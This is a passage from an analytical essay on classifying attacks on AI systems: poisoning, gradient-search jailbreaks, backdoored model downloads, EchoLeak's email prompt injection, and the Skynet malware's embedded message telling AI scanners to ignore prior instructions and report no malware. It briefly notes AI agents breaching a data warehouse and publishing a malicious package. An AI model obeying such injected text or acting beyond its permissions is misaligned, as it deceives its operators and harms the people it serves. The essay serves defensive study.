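Adversarial machine learning is harder to distinguish from attacks on generative systems. Both depend on learned behaviour, and attackers in both classes often have only black-box access. The type of model doesn't distinguish them either. Pearcy puts poisoning and model theft under adversarial machine learning, but the 250 poisoned documents and the Chinese companies' copying both targeted language models. NIST avoids the problem by treating all these attacks as one field.

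Repairs also overlap between the classes. EchoLeak exploited the way a model reads text, but Microsoft now blocks its route with an ordinary software fix that strips some links and images from outside content. Replacing stolen keys ended Storm-2139's access, and companies that installed LiteLLM's malicious release in March also had to replace their keys.

### A target, a purpose and a route

The classes overlap because their definitions use different criteria. Pearcy defines adversarial machine learning by its target, the model's algorithms. Attacks on generative systems share a purpose, which is to get forbidden content. Supply-chain attacks are defined by their route, through a vendor the victim trusts. Every attack has a target, a purpose and a route, so a single attack can meet all three definitions.

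For example, an intruder could replace the weights of an image generator on its official download page. The new weights might produce forbidden pictures whenever a prompt contained a secret word. The attack would alter the model's behaviour, get around its restrictions and reach users through a trusted platform.

Computer-security researchers dealt with such problems long before language models existed. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) set out criteria for a satisfactory taxonomy. Its categories should be mutually exclusive, so that filing an incident under one rules out the others, and exhaustive, so that every incident has a place. Classification should be repeatable, so that different people file the same incident the same way. The categories should also be unambiguous, widely accepted and useful. GovLoop's *Enhancing Collective Defense with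 Taxonomies for Operational Cyber Defense* credits the 1998 report with influencing the formats that organisations use to exchange security data automatically.

The image-generator example shows that the three classes can overlap, and they also don't cover every attack. Someone who steals an API key from public code and uses the model for ordinary work doesn't alter the model, copy it or ask it for anything forbidden. Flooding the insurance company's assistant with long requests until it stops answering also has no obvious place in the scheme.

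Real incident lists contain more cases that fit none of the three classes. F5's *CASI leaderboard shifts, developer role attack, and three concerning incidents* (2026) discusses three incidents, and only the LiteLLM compromise fits a class. In the second, an AI agent found and entered an unprotected data warehouse holding 131 terabytes. In the third, a packaging mistake exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A scheme for attacks on AI systems can reasonably leave out an attack on an ordinary database and an accidental leak, but anyone using it to sort "AI incidents" would need a fourth category.

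Researchers can measure repeatability by giving two people the same incidents and comparing how they file them. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of incidents that both people put in the same class, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each of them uses each class.

One analyst might file the eight cases as three of adversarial machine learning, two attacks on generative systems and three supply-chain attacks. A colleague might move EchoLeak to adversarial machine learning, because the email evaded a classifier, and the malicious model files to generative systems, because timdedid's template gave a model false instructions. They agree on six of the eight cases, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.75. Chance agreement is (3×4 + 2×2 + 3×2) / 64 = 0.34, which gives a kappa of 0.62, where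 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both analysts can defend their choices from Pearcy's wording, so more practice wouldn't make them agree.

### Attacks that fit two classes

A downloaded model with a backdoor is the clearest overlap. The attacker poisons the parameters and relies on a public repository to deliver them. Smith and Ingram describe poisoning and malware as separate dangers of the same download, and a company has to defend against each. A safetensors file can't run code, but it can carry a backdoor just as easily as a pickle file can. Further training might weaken the backdoor, but the code in a malicious pickle file would already have run by then.

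Some jailbreaks are also adversarial examples. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues adapted the gradient methods used against image classifiers to language models. They searched for a string s which, added to a forbidden request r, minimised

−log P(agreeing reply | r, s)

One attack on language models searches for a string that lowers the model's loss on a reply that begins by agreeing to help. A token, like a byte of malware, can't change by a tiny amount, so the attack software uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, tries them and keeps the best. Strings found on open models also worked on some commercial models.

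*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon et al., 2025) describes newer attacks that need only queries. The attacker asks a model to compare candidate inputs and uses its answers to improve them step by step. This can produce both text jailbreaks and adversarial examples involving images. However, people write many jailbreaks by hand in ordinary language, without such a search. These count as adversarial examples if the term covers any input designed to make a model misbehave, but not if it covers only altered versions of inputs the model handles correctly.

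EchoLeak does not meet Pearcy's definition of a generative-system attack, because it broke no content filter and produced nothing "harmful or illegal", although Pearcy's examples of the class include prompt injection. It would fit a broader definition that also covered making a system act against its operator's instructions. EchoLeak also evaded Microsoft's injection classifier, and Pearcy's scheme counts such evasion as adversarial machine learning.

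Supply-chain malware can also use AI coding assistants to spread. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, Mini Shai-Hulud and a later worm called Miasma exploited configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. Miasma put backdoors in 32 of Red Hat's cloud-services packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. If a configuration file contains a command that the assistant's software runs automatically, the attacker doesn't have to influence the model. If the attack depends on the model following text in the file, it includes indirect prompt injection. A defender would have to read the file to know which repair was needed.

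### Malware with a message for AI scanners

Malware analysts have begun to use language models to read suspicious programs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a program that its author called Skynet, which contained a message telling such a model to disregard its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. An anonymous user in the Netherlands had uploaded the program to VirusTotal in June 2025.

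Skynet looked unfinished. It tried to read files used for remote logins, including a private key, but only printed them on the screen. It also set up a connection through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Before doing any of this, it checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, an older way to avoid analysis.

Check Point Research had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 examine the code. Both models ignored the message and continued the analysis. That is good evidence that this message, which the researchers considered poorly written, is ineffective, but weak evidence about better ones. A successful injection could do more than produce a wrong verdict, because some analysts let the model run commands on a computer.

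Check Point predicts that such attempts will become more common and more sophisticated. It has an interest in that prediction because it sells security products, but it also reported that this attempt failed.

Skynet closely resembles the Cylance bypass. In both, someone added readable text to a malicious program to influence a detector, and the text did not change what the program did. Cylance's model treated strings from a game as statistical evidence that a file was harmless, whereas Skynet's message works only if a language model interprets it as an instruction. As more detectors use language models, malware authors could move from adversarial machine learning to prompt injection while still aiming to evade detection.

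### Recording target, technique, route and goal

Howard and Longstaff recorded the attacker's tool, the vulnerability, the target, the result and the attacker's objectives separately, rather than giving each incident a single label. Hansman's *A Taxonomy of Network and Computer Attack Methodologies* used four dimensions: vector, target, vulnerability and payload.

Simmons, Ellis and Shiva explain that the vulnerability in this later scheme can be recorded as a classification number or as one of Howard's criteria. A number works for EchoLeak, which has an entry in the public register of flaws, but it works less well for language models' general tendency to follow a stranger's instructions, because that isn't a flaw in one product.

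For attacks on AI systems, four fields resolve most of the overlaps:

| Attack | Target | Technique | Route | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model with a backdoor | The model's parameters | Poisoning | Model repository | Misbehaviour on a trigger |
| Jailbreak found by gradient search | A model trained to refuse | Adversarial input | The user's own request | Forbidden output |
| Skynet | A language model that analyses malware | Indirect prompt injection | Text inside the malware | A verdict of "harmless" |
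| EchoLeak | Copilot | Indirect prompt injection | Email | Theft of data |

Skynet used prompt injection as a technique, with evasion as the goal, so it can be classified as both. Its checks for virtual machines would go in a separate record, since they targeted the analysis environment and not the model.

A fifth field should give the result. MITRE's record of Skynet, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*, labels the case an "incident" and divides it into eight steps. The injection failed on both models tested, so a count of incidents based on that label alone would include a failed injection.

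Adding fields means more work and more possible combinations. Four fields with four options each give 4⁴ = 256 combinations. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, classified 4,299 incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center between 1989 and 1995. Spread evenly across 256 combinations, they would leave about 17 in each, so it makes more sense to count one field at a time. The extra work is feasible, since a public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, files each of its more than 7,000 entries under four frameworks, though someone would have to check a sample to find out how accurate the labels are.

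### The case for keeping three classes

The three classes roughly match the teams that handle them. At the insurance company, machine learning engineers handle adversarial attacks on the phishing filter because they can retrain it and check its training data. The assistant's developers handle generative-system attacks because they decide what it may read and do. IT staff handle supply-chain attacks because they control software versions and passwords. An engineer who hears "supply-chain attack" can therefore check packages and keys before testing the model's answers.

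The groups also need different skills. Foundjem and colleagues distinguish traditional threats, where the usual defences include firewalls and software updates, from threats to machine learning, which call for methods such as adversarial training and differential privacy. A company with plenty of people who can handle traditional threats may have nobody who can apply the machine-learning methods.

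Applegate and Stavrou note that most taxonomies classify attacks from the attacker's point of view. They describe an exception from 2004, in which Kevin Killourhy, Roy Maxion and Kymie Tan grouped attacks by the traces they left in the target system. The team used 25 attacks to test whether such groups could predict which attacks a detector would catch. Supply-chain attacks group quite well by shared defences, since isolation and short-lived credentials help against most of them.

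The generative class is a weaker grouping because its attacks need different defences. Restricting Copilot's access to files would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would not have stopped Storm-2139 from producing its images. Separating jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection would solve much of this problem, because providers deal with jailbreaks by filtering content and watching accounts, while developers deal with indirect prompt injection by limiting what an outsider's text can make the system do.

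### How often each class occurs

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks in each class. The number of recorded attacks depends on how many happen and what share people notice and report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 supply-chain attacks and 1,000 jailbreaks happened in a year, and that half of the supply-chain attacks but only 2% of the jailbreaks became public. There would be 50 records of supply-chain attacks and 20 of jailbreaks, so supply-chain attacks would look more than twice as common when they were actually a tenth as common. Real records probably also overstate supply-chain attacks relative to jailbreaks, because a malicious package leaves a file for researchers to find, while a successful jailbreaker has no reason to report anything.

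The AI Incident Database depends on public reports, so it misses harm that isn't publicly reported. Foundjem and colleagues took 12 of their 93 threats from it, 26 from ATLAS and 55 (59%) from research papers. ATLAS also includes demonstrations by researchers. The team extracted the details with a system based on a language model, which could have introduced errors. Each of the 93 entries is a kind of threat, so one that criminals use every day counts the same as one that a researcher tried once.

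ATLAS's maturity labels have a similar limit, since one real incident is enough to make a technique "realized". The number of "realized" techniques in each class would partly depend on how finely MITRE had divided that class.

OWASP's collection of 7,714 incidents is much larger, but its categories can't be converted into the three classes. The "unbounded consumption" category combines model theft with attacks on availability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that "excessive agency" includes damage from unexpected or ambiguous output. Such damage can happen without an attacker.

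OWASP's quarterly reviews select notable cases and don't attempt a count. OWASP describes its review of the second quarter of 2026 as six selected cases. The first-quarter review runs to April 11 and the second-quarter review starts on April 1, so a case from those days could appear in both. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the first-quarter review also included the theft of about 150 GB from Mexican government agencies, in which the attackers used AI to attack ordinary computers. An earlier OWASP review (2025) mixed documented exploits with research findings and invited readers to send in cases.

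SC Media's summary of the third-quarter review highlights the Hugging Face break-in, the package worms and the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published. All three involve packages or a hosting platform, and AI agents carried out two of them. None concerns distillation, although Anthropic published its figures on seven Chinese companies that quarter. The selection is better evidence of what worried security specialists in 2026 than of which attacks were most common.

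Security companies also help pay for this work. In September 2026 OWASP announced F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors. Industry contributors are probably more likely to know about attacks their own products detect, though sponsorship doesn't show that these companies influence the reviews.

HiddenLayer's surveys come closest to giving each class's share of breaches. Anvilogic's *HiddenLayer’s 2025 Threat Report Reveals 5 Leading AI Risks* (2025) summarises answers from 250 IT leaders, who traced 45% of reported breaches to malware from public model repositories and linked 33% to manipulated chatbots. The survey's regional shares for North America, Europe and Asia add up to 117%, which suggests that respondents could choose several answers, so the two figures may overlap.

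Many respondents may not have known how a breach began. Only half of the organisations scanned models before using them, and 32% monitored their AI systems. The 45% figure is also hard to reconcile with searches of Hugging Face, which found malicious code in a tiny fraction of models, unless victims were drawn to those few models or respondents used "breach" loosely. HiddenLayer sells protection against such models, so it benefits from a high figure.
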